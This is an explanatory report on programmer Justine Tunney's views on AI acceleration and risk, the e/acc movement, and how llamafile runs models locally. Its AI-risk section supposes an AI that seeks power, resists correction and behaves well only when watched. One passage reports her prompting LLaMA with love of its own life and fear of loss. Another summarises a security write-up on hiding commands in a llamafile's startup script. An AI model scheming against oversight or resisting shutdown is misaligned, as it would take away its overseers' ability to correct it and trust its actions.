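# Justine Tunney's views on AI acceleration and AI risk

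## Who is Justine Tunney, and what is effective accelerationism?

Justine Tunney is an American programmer who created llamafile, a tool that lets people run AI language models on their own computers. Some people describe her as sympathetic to effective accelerationism, an online movement whose supporters want faster technological progress, especially in AI. They also describe her as skeptical of AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction. Each description covers several beliefs, and a person can hold some of them without the others.

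### Tunney's career

Tunney first drew public attention through politics. In July 2011 she started the Twitter account @occupywallst and the website of Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement against economic inequality that occupied a New York park that September. She joined Google as a software engineer in 2012. Her politics then changed a good deal. In 2014 she petitioned the US government to hand its administration to the technology industry, and she has taken inspiration from the anti-democratic writer Curtis Yarvin.

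In 2016, while working at Google, Tunney noticed that many open-source projects depended on a version of Apache Commons, a widely used software library, that had a serious security hole. She recruited 50 colleagues to help during the work time Google gives employees for their own projects. They found 2,600 vulnerable projects and began sending in fixes.

Her main work outside Google has been Cosmopolitan, a library of basic routines that programs written in C use to read files, manage memory and deal with the operating system. Programmers normally produce separate versions of a program for Windows, macOS and Linux, but with Cosmopolitan they can produce a single file that runs on all three. Tunney released its third edition on October 31, 2023. About a month later, she and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, released the first llamafile, which uses the same technique to run AI models.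 As lead developer, she then worked on making llamafile faster. At one point it ran models on ordinary processors between 1.3 and 5 times faster than llama.cpp, the open-source program by Georgi Gerganov that it builds on.

Tunney describes what she did next in *Social Animus*, an essay published on her website on May 28, 2026. Around the start of Donald Trump's second term, in early 2025, she returned to Google to improve the performance of its tensor processing units, the chips Google designs for AI, for its Gemini models. By the time of the essay, she had left Google and was an independent open-source programmer. A new team at Mozilla maintains llamafile, and Tunney has gone back to working on Cosmopolitan, where she had just made one of the sorting routines 1.5 to 3 times faster.

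### How effective accelerationism began

In May 2022 a Twitter user under the name "Beff Jezos" announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, and set out the idea in a newsletter with three other pseudonymous writers. The name combines accelerationism and effective altruism. Accelerationism originated with the British philosopher Nick Land, who saw capitalism and technology as a force remaking society and thought people should intensify it. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good, and many of its members count AI among the greatest dangers. Nadia Asparouhova writes in *Tech Strikes Back*, an essay in The New Atlantis, that the name was a jab at effective altruists and that Jezos later admitted the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost".

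The founders' own recollections fit that, and suggest that they shared an opponent before they had a doctrine. In a public conversation in March 2023, transcribed by diyhpl.us as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos described working in physics, opening anonymous accounts and meeting another founder, "bayeslord", in Twitter's live audio rooms. They bonded over mocking effective altruists and the AI safety community, the researchers and advocates who work to prevent harm from advanced AI.

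That opponent became much more visible in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause work on anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In May leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that warned of the risk of extinction from AI. Asparouhova interprets e/acc's growth as a reaction to technologists publicly worrying about their own work. The investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their online profiles. Adherents began calling their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists, or "doomers", a mostly derogatory name for people who think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.

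Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon had also co-founded Extropic, a company that develops chips for AI, so he stands to profit from the growth he recommends. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, argues more generally in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that effective altruism and e/acc both let rich technologists justify nearly anything they already wanted to do. Her charge is a reason to read the movement's arguments with some suspicion, but it does not settle whether they are sound.

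### What the founders claim

The fullest early statement of those arguments is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Beff Jezos and bayeslord published on July 10, 2022. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", the idea that matter with a supply of outside energy tends to rearrange itself so that it absorbs and spreads out more of that energy. Behind it stands a result from statistical physics, the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which in simplified form is:

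P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy (loosely, the disorder) that a process adds to the world, and k is a constant of nature. A process that produces a lot of entropy is exponentially more likely to happen than to run backwards. Verdon and bayeslord infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. Life does this, and intelligence helps life do it better. They consider capitalism a form of intelligence because it steers resources to the companies and other "meta-organisms" that are useful to civilization. They conclude that growth follows the "will of the universe", and e/acc is the decision to support it.

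The argument from physics to policy is weak. The theorem compares a process with its own reverse and does not rank possible futures. A forest fire also produces entropy quickly. An outcome also isn't good just because it is likely. One reader made that objection in a comment on the newsletter, with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer, saying the universe wills her body to become nutrients for younger living things.

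Verdon and bayeslord's case against regulation is stronger and doesn't depend on thermodynamics. They argue that regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system, that their information is incomplete and gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top harms everything below. They also cite Fisher's theorem of natural selection. In their version, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. On this view, uniform rules slow adaptation because they reduce variety. They conclude that it is best to let the market find uses for a new technology. This is an old argument for markets restated in biological terms, and it works well where people can survive their mistakes and learn from them. But the dispute about AI risk is largely over whether AI could lead to a mistake that nobody survives.

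The founders' most unusual claim is that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Verdon belongs to the movement's self-described post-humanist wing, which holds that intelligence will have to move into other materials to spread to the stars. Some people fear that the machines that came after us would be intelligent but feel nothing. Verdon and bayeslord reply, without offering evidence, that conscious intelligences would outcompete such "zombie" ones in evolution. Someone who accepts all this might not consider the replacement of humans by machines a catastrophe.

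It is unclear how many adherents accept this view. In *what is up with e acc*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant described most of them as apolitical people who like new technology and expect it to make lives longer and better. Another replied that many are more openly interested in AI as humanity's successor. The founders have also denied being indifferent to danger. The New Atlantis essay quotes bayeslord supporting work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend: "we think reliability engineering is valuable work".

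### The movement in 2026

By 2026 the movement's ideas had spread well beyond the people who use its name, though the evidence for this comes mostly from critics. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes a belief that there is a moral duty to build artificial general intelligence (AI that surpasses people at intellectual work in general) as quickly as possible. She argues that the thinking behind this belief is no longer confined to the fringes of the industry, and points out that SpaceX's pitch to investors before its stock market launch in June relied heavily on the imminent arrival of such AI. A wave of online attacks on people who warn about AI followed a widely shared resignation. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, traces much of the promotion of these attacks to industry insiders and political groups, and reports that the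 arguments have gained support among several politicians and in the White House. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, reports that on September 16 an X account with links to the US Department of War rejected effective altruism, e/acc's original target, declaring that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country".

Someone can oppose AI safety advocates without belonging to e/acc. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide from the news agency AFP, describes opposing camps with a cautious middle between them. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) goes further, describing many perspectives instead of two sides.

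### The argument for AI risk

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to develop the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, which goes roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build systems more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, and they may succeed. Developers don't write such a system's goals by hand but train it until its behavior looks right, so it may have learned aims that differ from the intended ones in situations nobody tested. More intelligence would not fix this, because a system's skill at reaching goals does not determine what its goals are. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a system with the wrong aims would have reason to gain power, resist correction and behave well while people were watching. A capable enough system would succeed, and humanity would not get a second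 try. Competition between companies and between countries also pushes developers to release systems before anyone can reliably check their aims.

A skeptic of this argument has to doubt at least one of its four steps: that AI will become so capable, that training will leave it with dangerous aims, that people will fail to notice in time, and that such a system could overpower the humans and other AI systems around it. Disliking the people who make the argument doesn't refute any of these steps. Someone can also find each step plausible and still think the whole unlikely. Giving each step an even chance, supposing the earlier ones have happened, yields a probability of about 6 percent. A catastrophe would then be unlikely, but many people would still want to do something about a risk of that size.

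### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about e/acc and AI risk tend to mix four claims:

- Faster AI progress is good.
- An AI catastrophe is unlikely.
- Regulation is worse than the danger it addresses.
- A few companies should not control AI.

A person can believe that faster progress is good and reject the other three. For example, a medical researcher might take the danger seriously but expect AI to cure enough diseases to justify the risk. She might also want a strict safety regulator, and be happy for a few rich companies to do the work because they will do it soonest. The LessWrong participant who described e/acc as mostly apolitical says its adherents reason similarly, believing either that rogue AI is vanishingly unlikely or that the expected deaths are few compared with the expected lives saved. If moving faster adds one percentage point to the chance that everyone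 dies, the expected toll is about 80 million people, more than the roughly 60 million who now die in a year from all causes. Faster progress would have to save a great many lives to make up for that, even before counting future generations.

Believing that catastrophe is unlikely is not in itself a reason to want AI sooner. Someone may think the technology too limited to threaten humanity and still want laws against the harm it does to workers, without caring much who owns it. White comes close to this position, though she does care who holds the power and wants an industry that serves more than a few people like its present leaders. She faults both effective altruists and effective accelerationists for assuming that a super-powerful AI is coming soon, which she thinks draws attention away from biased algorithms, hidden labor and the rights of artists.

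A person can also oppose regulation while fearing AI and wanting it to slow down, because they expect government rules to make things worse, for instance by driving the work into secret military programs. Such a person could prefer to leave AI with a handful of careful companies. Verdon and bayeslord's points about poor information and corruption would support this pessimist's position as well as an optimist's.

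Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe has reason to object to control by a few companies, since firms that race for profit may cut corners. That person may want both a slowdown and strict laws. An enthusiast for speed may not mind concentrated power. In a podcast interview that Mollman reported in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (2023), Verdon defended the influence of billionaires as "kind of proof-of-stake voting", a reference to cryptocurrency systems in which larger holdings carry more weight. People who object to concentrated control disagree about the remedy. Some want governments to break up the companies or own the technology. Others want developers to release open-weight models, so that anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run the model.

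## What has Tunney said about accelerating AI and about its risks?

In the posts, essays and interviews that turn up in web searches, Tunney does not mention effective accelerationism or its leading figures, call anyone a doomer, discuss the AI safety community or take a position on regulating AI. She may have done so elsewhere. She has accounts on X and on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and web searches find only some of what people post there. They turn up only two of her X posts. One, from August 2024, is about a software release, and the programmer Simon Willison links to it. The other is a joke from 2014. A follow, a like or a repost would not show what she believes, because people often follow and share things they disagree with.

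Her website doesn't make her views on these questions clear either. In January 2026 its index, *Justine Tunney's Web Page*, listed about twenty posts, nearly all on programming, and only one had a title about how companies should build AI. *Justine Tunney*, a conference profile from AI Engineer, lists the ideas behind her work as portability, speed, wider access to large models and credit for programmers. The profile uses the phrase "open acceleration" to refer to making graphics cards do a model's arithmetic without bulky proprietary software.

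So anyone who calls her an accelerationist or an AI-risk skeptic based on these writings is interpreting remarks she made about other things. People conflate the four claims about speed, catastrophe, regulation, and control by a few companies. A remark of hers may endorse one of these claims, but more often it only resembles one in wording or mood, and she says nothing about some of them.

### Her remarks in favor of AI

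*AI Training Shouldn't Erase Authorship* (2024) is mostly a complaint about the industry, but it ends with Tunney's most enthusiastic sentence about AI: "If AI makes a better world possible, we must build it." This is the nearest she comes to endorsing faster progress, but her statement is conditional, and she doesn't say that people must hurry. Many people in the AI safety community could agree with it.

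A few lines earlier she mentions polls in which fewer than 20 percent of Americans trust AI scientists. She thinks these scientists deserve more trust because no group is doing more "to elevate the universe to a higher state of complexity". Her wording resembles that of the e/acc manifesto, but her conclusion is narrower. *E/acc rising*, by Michelle Santiago Cortés, quotes the manifesto on the universe as "an optimization process creating life which constantly expands". Verdon and bayeslord argue from this account that people have a duty to speed up growth and leave markets alone, while Tunney concludes only that AI scientists have earned more trust. She may not have taken the idea from them, since the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer was already describing progress as growing complexity in the 1850s.

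In an undated text on her website, which refers to events of December 2024, Tunney writes that AI is an opportunity to try "building something better than the way we were made". This sounds closer to the movement's post-humanist wing. She had also called AI "a new kind of child" in the authorship essay. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *based beff jezos and the accelerationists*, the e/acc founders recommend working directly on technology that would move intelligence out of biology sooner. Tunney could mean something similar, or she could be expressing the hope parents have that their children will turn out better than they did.

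Tunney next says that she invented a file format to help language models live a long time. She compares llamafile to Ruffle, a program that keeps old Flash animations and games working after browsers dropped the format, and hopes that people will be able to talk to old models much as they can still play Apple II games. The passage resembles the post-humanist view, but she doesn't discuss the pace of development in it, and someone who wants to keep old models running may or may not want new ones sooner.

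In *Social Animus*, her essay of May 2026, Tunney discusses what groups suffer for gaining knowledge that others think they shouldn't have. She calls Prometheus, who took fire from the gods and gave it to humanity, the first technologist. She then describes a film about poor students who pass a calculus exam and have to retake it because the authorities don't believe their scores. She plainly favors spreading knowledge, but she draws no conclusion about AI policy. Both remarks are easy to misread out of context; an accelerationist, for example, might well like the Prometheus story, with regulators in the role of the gods.

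In the same essay, she wants the Mozilla team that now maintains llamafile to "move fast and break things", once Facebook's motto. Her reason is that the files she has already released will keep working and anyone can rebuild her old versions exactly, so no mistake by the new team can take the software away from its users. Her advice depends on mistakes being reversible, so it doesn't apply to an AI catastrophe, and she doesn't suggest that it does.

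Tunney's constant talk of speed can also cause confusion, because she nearly always means inference speed, or how quickly a trained model produces its output, rather than how fast companies should develop the next model. In *Llamafile* (2024), a conference talk she gave with Stephen Hood of Mozilla, she said that performance matters but "what we care about is intelligence". She had put 512 gigabytes of memory in her own computer to run larger models, and was happy to wait longer for a better answer.

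She does favor wider access. On April 5, 2023, a few weeks after the open letter calling for a pause, Tunney (2023) welcomed llama.cpp's role in making the benefits of language models "more widely accessible to the public". She didn't mention the letter or any danger, but the post is about loading files into memory efficiently, so she had little reason to.

### How dangerous she thinks AI is

Tunney gives no probability of a catastrophe in any of these writings and doesn't respond to any step in the argument that one could happen. She comes closest to a view in *Bash One-Liners for LLMs*, a tutorial she published in December 2023 and updated in July 2024, where she describes a language model as "basically a database querying tool". Someone who thinks of AI this way might find it hard to imagine it seizing power.

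She was explaining why her favorite chatbot was the original LLaMA, which Meta had released for researchers without the fine-tuning that makes a model behave like an assistant. She wrote that she wouldn't want a database prompt "fine-tuned to argue with me". She wanted to see what the model had learned and to get the same answer each time, which is also why she turned its randomness down to zero. Her remark resembles a common complaint that safety training produces models that lecture users and refuse reasonable requests, but she doesn't mention safety.

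Elsewhere in the tutorial, Tunney warns that a model's output is "normally wild and unpredictable", and shows how to control it with a grammar, a set of rules for what the model may print. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the program rules out every token that would break the grammar. If the grammar permits only "yes" or "no", the model can print nothing else. Tunney used this method to let a model rename her image files without producing names that would break a script. It's a sensible precaution, although it doesn't guarantee that an answer is true.

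She also describes making LLaMA more respectful with a prompt that gives it goals of its own, love of its own life, fear of loss and the belief that the user is saving it. This was a trick for getting better conversation from a 2023 model that could only print text, and it doesn't show what she would do with a more capable system. It may still trouble readers who worry about AI systems resisting shutdown.

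In the tutorial, Tunney wrote that language models were "clowns at math" and mediocre programmers. This was reasonable for the open models of the time. Models have since become very good at both, so it would be unfair to quote the remark now as evidence that she doubts AI's abilities.

By August 2024, Tunney was writing as though AI would become very powerful. In the authorship essay, she anticipates "a world of infinite automation and infinite surveillance", in which survival will depend on "being the least boring person". She recalls thinking in 2015 that the field was overhyped, and adds that "now it feels like the walls are closing in". She may have been exaggerating for effect, but these remarks suggest that she expects a lot from the technology. She does not say whether she thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. If she doubts it, her reason is probably not that she thinks AI will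 stay weak. The harms she describes are losses of livelihood, recognition and independence, and a person can fear all of those while finding extinction far-fetched.

### The authorship essay

Most of *AI Training Shouldn't Erase Authorship* is about credit. Tunney publishes her code under the ISC license, which lets anyone use it for free as long as they keep her copyright notice. Programmers who do this give up most of their power to charge for their work, so their reward is largely reputation. People see a name at the top of a file, remember who helped them, and may later offer that person work.

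She argues that AI training breaks this arrangement. Companies collect her code and train their models on it, but when she asked Claude, Anthropic's model, what code she had written, it couldn't answer and misidentified her as a political activist. She suspects that companies treat programmers' names as private information and delete them, along with copyright notices and the record of who wrote each change. The knowledge survives without the names of the people who produced it, as if calculus textbooks remained but nobody had heard of Isaac Newton. She thinks this would weaken science and technology, which have long relied on recognition to motivate people. She isn't sure she would have taken up programming as a child without role models like Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux.

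Tunney wants AI models trained on her code to retain the fact that she helped, and she doesn't ask companies to stop training on it. She believes AI could become better at giving credit than anything before it, by tracing where ideas came from and finding overlooked contributors.

Her explanation for Claude's ignorance is a guess. Even if nobody had deleted her name, a model might fail to connect her with her code, because newspapers wrote far more about Occupy Wall Street than about C libraries, and models learn best what appears often in their training data. She also says the ISC license already requires what she is asking for. The license requires people to keep the notice in copies of the software, but she doesn't address the disputed question of whether a trained model is a copy. Her complaint about credit doesn't depend on either point, though, since a company could preserve authors'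 names because it is fair, even if the law doesn't require it.

Doing so would hardly slow AI down. Tunney relies on a private license and an appeal to developers, and does not call for a new law or regulator. Her approach is compatible with almost any opinion about regulation. The essay does not discuss the claim that regulation is worse than the danger it addresses.

Much more of it is about who holds power. Tunney writes that OpenAI believes its invention will "dominate 100% of the economy", and accuses the company of wanting to take everything and "reduce us all to talking animals". She is scathing about the new democracy she says its employees envision, in which people live on an allowance from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while computers interview them to find out what they want. In the undated text, she says that the purpose of llamafile was to democratize AI, and that she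 believed in it. Together, these statements amount to a limited endorsement of the claim that a few companies should not control AI.

Tunney doesn't object to every large technology company. In the same essay she praises Google for sending readers to the people who made websites, which gave influence to those who shared what they knew. Within a year she was working at Google again, on the chips behind Gemini. She seems to object less to OpenAI's size than to its taking people's work and giving them too little in return. In his part of their joint talk, Hood argued more generally that a few big companies could end up controlling machine intelligence and that open source is the answer. Tunney's complaint in that talk was narrower. She doubted that a program deserved the name "open source" if it spent most of its time running a proprietary component.

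### The 2014 petition and Curtis Yarvin

Ten years before she attacked OpenAI's ambitions, Tunney petitioned the US government to transfer its administrative authority to the technology industry. According to The Independent, she posted the petition on March 19, 2014, and it also proposed retiring all government employees on full pensions and making Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, "CEO of America". The petition had 12 signatures when The Stranger's *You can't argue with a lede like this one* (2014) appeared the next day, and 29 by the following Monday, according to TechZone360's *Could, Should Eric Schmidt Become CEO of America?* (2014).

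It is hard to tell how serious she was. She said the change would "prevent further American decline", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Occupy founder wants to replace Obama with Google's executive chairman*. In an explanation published by Vice, she argued that Google treated its workers better than any employer in history, so workers elsewhere might ask it to run their government. She said that as an anarchist she had failed to overthrow corporate rule, and would settle for "finding a better corporation to run our government". Vice called the petition a stunt. In the X post mentioned earlier, which dates from the same week, she laments that she will never be half as good as "weev", a notorious internet troll. Corey Pein's *Mouthbreathing Machiavellis Dream of a Silicon Reich* (2014) treats the episode more seriously, and opens its account of neoreaction, the anti-democratic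 movement around Yarvin, with her petition.

Tunney wrote the petition eight years before e/acc existed, and its demands don't mention AI. It bears some resemblance to opposing AI regulation, since a technology industry that ran the government would be regulating itself. But her politics had already changed a lot between Occupy Wall Street in 2011 and the petition, and they may have changed again since. Her later writing on concentrated power conflicts with the petition. One could reconcile the two by supposing that she trusted Google in 2014 and distrusted OpenAI in 2024, but that would be a judgment about two companies, not a theory of how to govern AI.

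Her interest in Yarvin is even weaker evidence of her views on AI. It can look relevant because Nick Land, whose accelerationism gave e/acc half its name, also wrote admiringly about Yarvin's ideas. In the undated text, Tunney says that critics accuse her of hating democracy because she enjoyed reading Yarvin's blog twelve years earlier, and that she once had dinner with him and liked it. Enjoying his blog doesn't mean she agreed with his politics, and she doesn't say how much of them she accepted then or accepts now. Even if she agreed with him about elections, she could hold almost any view on AI.

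She replies to those critics by asking how she could hate democracy when llamafile, her project with Mozilla, was meant to democratize AI. She also points out that she named Cosmopolitan after cosmopolitan liberalism. The name is some evidence about her politics. Llamafile is weaker evidence, because "democratize" in the technology industry usually means "make widely available", and a person could want everyone to have a language model without supporting democracy.

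## How does llamafile let people run AI on their own computers?

To run an open-weight model, a person needs its weights and an inference program that does arithmetic with them. A llamafile contains both, so there is nothing else to install. Willison (2024) tried one containing Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion weights. He downloaded a 20.5-gigabyte file to his Mac, typed one command to mark it as a program and another to start it, and was soon using the model in his browser.

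### One file for six operating systems

An operating system checks the first few bytes of a program to see what kind of file it is. Windows programs start with the letters MZ, a leftover from MS-DOS. Linux and Mac programs each start with a different code, so no single file can start with all three.

Tunney described a way around this in *αcτµαlly pδrταblε εxεcµταblε* (2020). Unix-like systems, such as macOS, Linux and the BSD family, have a program called a shell, which runs commands that are typed or saved in a file called a script. Modern scripts usually begin with a line naming the program that should run them. Scripts for the shell in Unix Sixth Edition, from the 1970s, had no such line, so they could begin with almost anything, including MZ.

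Her files begin with the characters `MZqFpD='`. Windows recognizes the MZ, skips the section meant for MS-DOS and runs the Windows program further on. A Unix shell interprets the same characters as an instruction to store some text under the name MZqFpD. The quotation mark opens the text, so the shell treats the binary data after it as text until it reaches the closing mark. The shell then runs the commands that follow, which sit in the section that Windows skips. In the 2020 version, these commands overwrote the start of the file with the opening bytes that the computer's operating system required, then ran the file again. Tunney (2022) later released a loader of about 4 kilobytes that puts the program into memory without copying it first.

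According to llamafile's documentation, the file contains one build for Intel and AMD processors and another for ARM processors, and the script starts the one that matches the computer's processor. Cosmopolitan handles the differences between operating systems, because its routines include code for Windows, macOS, Linux, FreeBSD, OpenBSD and NetBSD.

Llamafile stores the weights in a ZIP archive inside the same file. ZIP archives normally compress their contents, but llamafile leaves the weights uncompressed so the program can use them without extracting them first. Windows can't run programs larger than 4 gigabytes, so Windows users have to keep bigger models in a separate file.

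Combining a model with a program also makes the model riskier to download from a stranger. Protect AI's *Balancing Velocity and Vulnerability with llamafile* (2025) describes an attack that hides commands in the opening script while the model still works normally. Llamafile can restrict what its own program does, but only on some systems, and an attacker who modifies the file can remove the restriction. Protect AI sells a scanner for such files, so it benefits from concern about the danger, but it also recommends a free precaution, which is to get the program from Mozilla and load the weights separately.

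### Loading the weights

Before llamafile existed, Tunney began working on local AI by helping to change how llama.cpp loaded models. The program originally copied the weights from the file into its own memory. Operating systems also keep recently read files in spare memory, called the file cache, so the computer could hold the weights twice. The copy could also push the weights out of the cache, and then the program had to read them from the disk again the next time it started.

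The alternative is memory mapping, which uses a system function called mmap. This function makes the file available at a memory address, and the operating system loads each piece from the disk when the program first uses it. The program works directly from the file cache, so it needs no second copy.

The contributors first put mmap underneath the existing loading code, but that code still copied the weights, and loading time improved by only 18 percent. Tunney then built a crude prototype that kept all of the program's working data in a mapped file, which showed that loading could be almost instant. A proper implementation required the weights to have the same layout on disk as in memory. A contributor called Slaren added mapping for the smallest LLaMA model, which already met that condition, and Tunney redesigned the file format for the larger ones. The largest had been split into eight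 files with their contents interleaved, and her conversion program joined them into one 38-gigabyte file.

In her post of April 5, 2023, Tunney announced that LLaMA now loaded "100x faster using half as much memory". The 100x figure refers only to loading the weights, not to how fast the model answers, and she warned that users would still have to wait for it to process their prompt. The gain is also much smaller on the first run after restarting the computer than on later runs, when the weights are still in the cache. Mapping the weights into memory seems instant because the system puts off reading them from disk, but she notes that LLaMA needs all of them as soon as it starts work.

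The memory figure refers to the second copy of the model, and the model itself doesn't shrink. Tunney's example was a version of LLaMA with 30 billion weights. It took up 20 gigabytes in compressed form, so one copy would fit comfortably on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, but two would not.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Once the weights are loaded, the model reads the prompt and then writes its answer one token at a time. The computer's arithmetic speed limits how fast the model reads the prompt, and its memory speed limits how fast the model writes the answer.

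Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, has about 7 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill about 14 gigabytes. To write one token, the processor has to fetch essentially all of them from memory and do about one multiplication and one addition with each. If the memory can deliver 90 gigabytes a second, the processor can read the weights about six times a second, so it can't write more than about six tokens a second, however fast it calculates. Kawrakow (2024), in *July 2024*, saw this limit on a 16-core desktop processor. For many compressed formats, writing speed peaked at only four threads, or parallel streams of work.

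The tokens in a prompt are all available from the start, so the processor can fetch a weight once and use it for many of them. For a prompt of 215 tokens, fetching the weights once would take about 0.16 seconds, but the arithmetic takes an ordinary processor several seconds because it involves 2 × 7 billion × 215, or about 3 trillion, operations. The same difference between reading and writing appears in data centers. In *How fast can an LLM go?*, Finn calculates that a model ten times as large needs about 145 trillion operations to read 1,024 tokens, which powerful hardware could do in 37 milliseconds, and that memory speed limits the same hardware when it writes for a few users at a time.

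Nearly all of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication:

C_ij = Σ_k A_ik × B_kj

Here A holds the weights and B has a column of numbers for each token in the prompt. Each number in the result C comes from multiplying a row of A by a column of B, term by term, and adding up the products. A simple program does this with three nested loops. The outer two choose the row i and the column j, and the inner one steps through the terms, indexed by k. The inner loop loads two numbers for every multiplication, so the processor spends much of its time loading.

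Unrolling a loop means writing out several of its rounds so that the program does them together. Tunney advises against unrolling the inner loop, because computers can generally do that on their own. She unrolls the outer loops, so the program calculates a block of results at once. For a block with four rows and four columns, the program loads four numbers from A and four from B at each step along k, and combines them into 16 products. This takes half a load per multiplication instead of two. The running totals stay in registers, which are small, very fast storage inside the processor. Processors with more register space can handle larger blocks, so her code also uses AVX-512, a set of instructions for processors with that extra space.

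The trick helps much less with writing. When the model works on a single new token, B has only one column, so there is little chance to reuse a weight after fetching it. In her talk with Hood, Tunney did report a fourfold improvement in writing speed on an Intel processor, but she didn't name the model or the settings. If memory limits writing speed, a gain that large suggests the older program was using the processor badly.

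### How much faster it became

Tunney offered her code to llama.cpp in 2024, and Mozilla, which had paid for the work, let her change the code's license to the one llama.cpp uses. Her description of the change, *ggml : add llamafile sgemm*, includes a test on an Intel Core i9-14900K, a fast desktop processor. With her changes, the speed at which Mistral 7B processed a 215-token prompt rose from 13 to 52 tokens a second, which cut the wait before the answer began from about 16.5 seconds to about 4.

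She calls this a fivefold improvement, but by her figures it is fourfold. Part of the gain came from a separate fix. The i9-14900K has fast cores and slower, energy-saving ones, and the program now excludes the slower ones when setting the number of threads. That fix worked only on Linux. She expected a gain of about 40 percent for two common compressed formats.

The best-known claim about llamafile's speed is that it was 30 to 500 percent faster. Hood said in the talk that the gain depended on the processor, the model and the weights. According to the conference's write-up, the claim compares llamafile with llama.cpp at reading prompts on ordinary processors, with weights stored at 16 bits or in one 8-bit format. So someone who asks a short question and gets a long answer would notice a much smaller difference.

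The comparison also dates from before llama.cpp adopted her code. In a second set of measurements, also titled *July 2024*, Kawrakow found that llama.cpp was at most 25 percent slower than his own version when reading prompts in three formats, and he credited Tunney's code for this result. In several formats that her code didn't cover, his version was about two to four times as fast. Kawrakow had contributed to llamafile, but he was comparing llama.cpp with his own competing program and had no obvious reason to make llama.cpp look good.

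### Replacing Nvidia's library

Tunney calls her matrix code tinyBLAS, after BLAS, a long-standing set of routines for this kind of arithmetic. She also uses the name for a library that does this arithmetic on graphics cards (GPUs). Programs that run models on Nvidia's cards normally rely on cuBLAS, Nvidia's version of BLAS, and Tunney says many projects had to include about 500 megabytes of it in their downloads.

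cuBLAS was inconveniently large. It was also proprietary, and because models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, Tunney doubted whether programs that relied on it deserved to be called open source. With tinyBLAS, a llamafile on Windows needs only the graphics card's driver. Nvidia's driver is largely proprietary, so tinyBLAS reduces dependence on the company but doesn't end it.

### Mozilla's reasons

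Hood, who led Mozilla's open-source AI work, gave the organization's reasons in the first part of the talk. He worried about a few companies controlling AI, much as one company nearly controlled the web in the 1990s. He thought such control would be bad for equity and for users' sense of privacy, safety and agency. By safety he meant how secure people feel when they use a product, and he didn't mention catastrophe.

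He also had practical reasons. GPUs are expensive and hard to get, and they use a lot of electricity. The world is already full of ordinary processors that could do some of the work. A llamafile works without an internet connection, and Hood promised that "no bits leave your machine". Mozilla was offering other local AI projects up to $100,000 each.

Hood made these arguments, and Tunney didn't repeat them in her half of the talk. Her own aims of democratizing AI and keeping old models usable overlap with his. In the April 2023 post, written before llamafile existed, she also mentioned saving businesses money.

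Hood's remedy was open source, because it brings transparency. Programmers can read llamafile's code, but nobody can learn what a model will do by reading the billions of numbers in its weights. Llamafile also depends on companies such as Meta and Google to train models and release the weights, so those companies still decide what to build, even though llamafile's users don't need their servers.

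### The project in 2026

Mozilla.ai, a company that Mozilla founded, now maintains llamafile. *llamafile Returns* explained that the project needed reworking to use newer features of llama.cpp. Tunney's version had diverged from llama.cpp, so supporting a new model could take a lot of extra work. The new team started again from a current copy of llama.cpp and added Cosmopolitan's portability to it. *llamafile Reloaded* announced the result, version 0.10.0, which came out in March 2026. This version can run models that interpret images or operate other software, and can connect Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to a model on the user's own computer. The team acknowledged that the new version still lacked some features of the old one.

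Version 0.10.5 followed in the summer. According to *llamafile v0.10.5*, it runs Ternary Bonsai 27B, a compressed model in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1. Each weight takes about 1.6 bits instead of the usual 16, so 27 billion weights need roughly 5 gigabytes rather than 54. This kind of compression can also speed up text generation, because the processor has less data to fetch for each token.

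In *Social Animus*, Tunney says the rebuild made mixture-of-experts models 15 times slower. These models divide many of their weights into groups, called experts, and use only a few groups for each token. They suit ordinary computers well because memory is fairly cheap to add but hard to speed up. Tunney said in 2024 that one user had run Mixtral 8x22B, a large model of this kind, on a $350 processor.

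Tunney attributes the figure to a report by the new team, but doesn't say which model, processor or stage of the work it applies to. She says the slowdown happened because the team hasn't yet restored Kawrakow's code and because llama.cpp had stopped accepting her own changes. This is plausible, since the old version had special code for these models. Phoronix's *Llamafile 0.8.5 Delivers Greater Performance* listed faster matrix multiplication for them among that release's improvements. Anyone who needs the old speed can still download an earlier version, but it won't run many of the newest models.

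### How many organizations use it

Tunney also writes in *Social Animus* that a third of organizations use llamafile, more than use llama.cpp or Anthropic's toolkit for programmers. She cites *The State of AI in the Cloud 2025*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, which Google now owns. Protect AI cites a nearly identical figure, 32 percent, from the same report, but describes it as a share of "self-hosted AI development", meaning AI that organizations run themselves.

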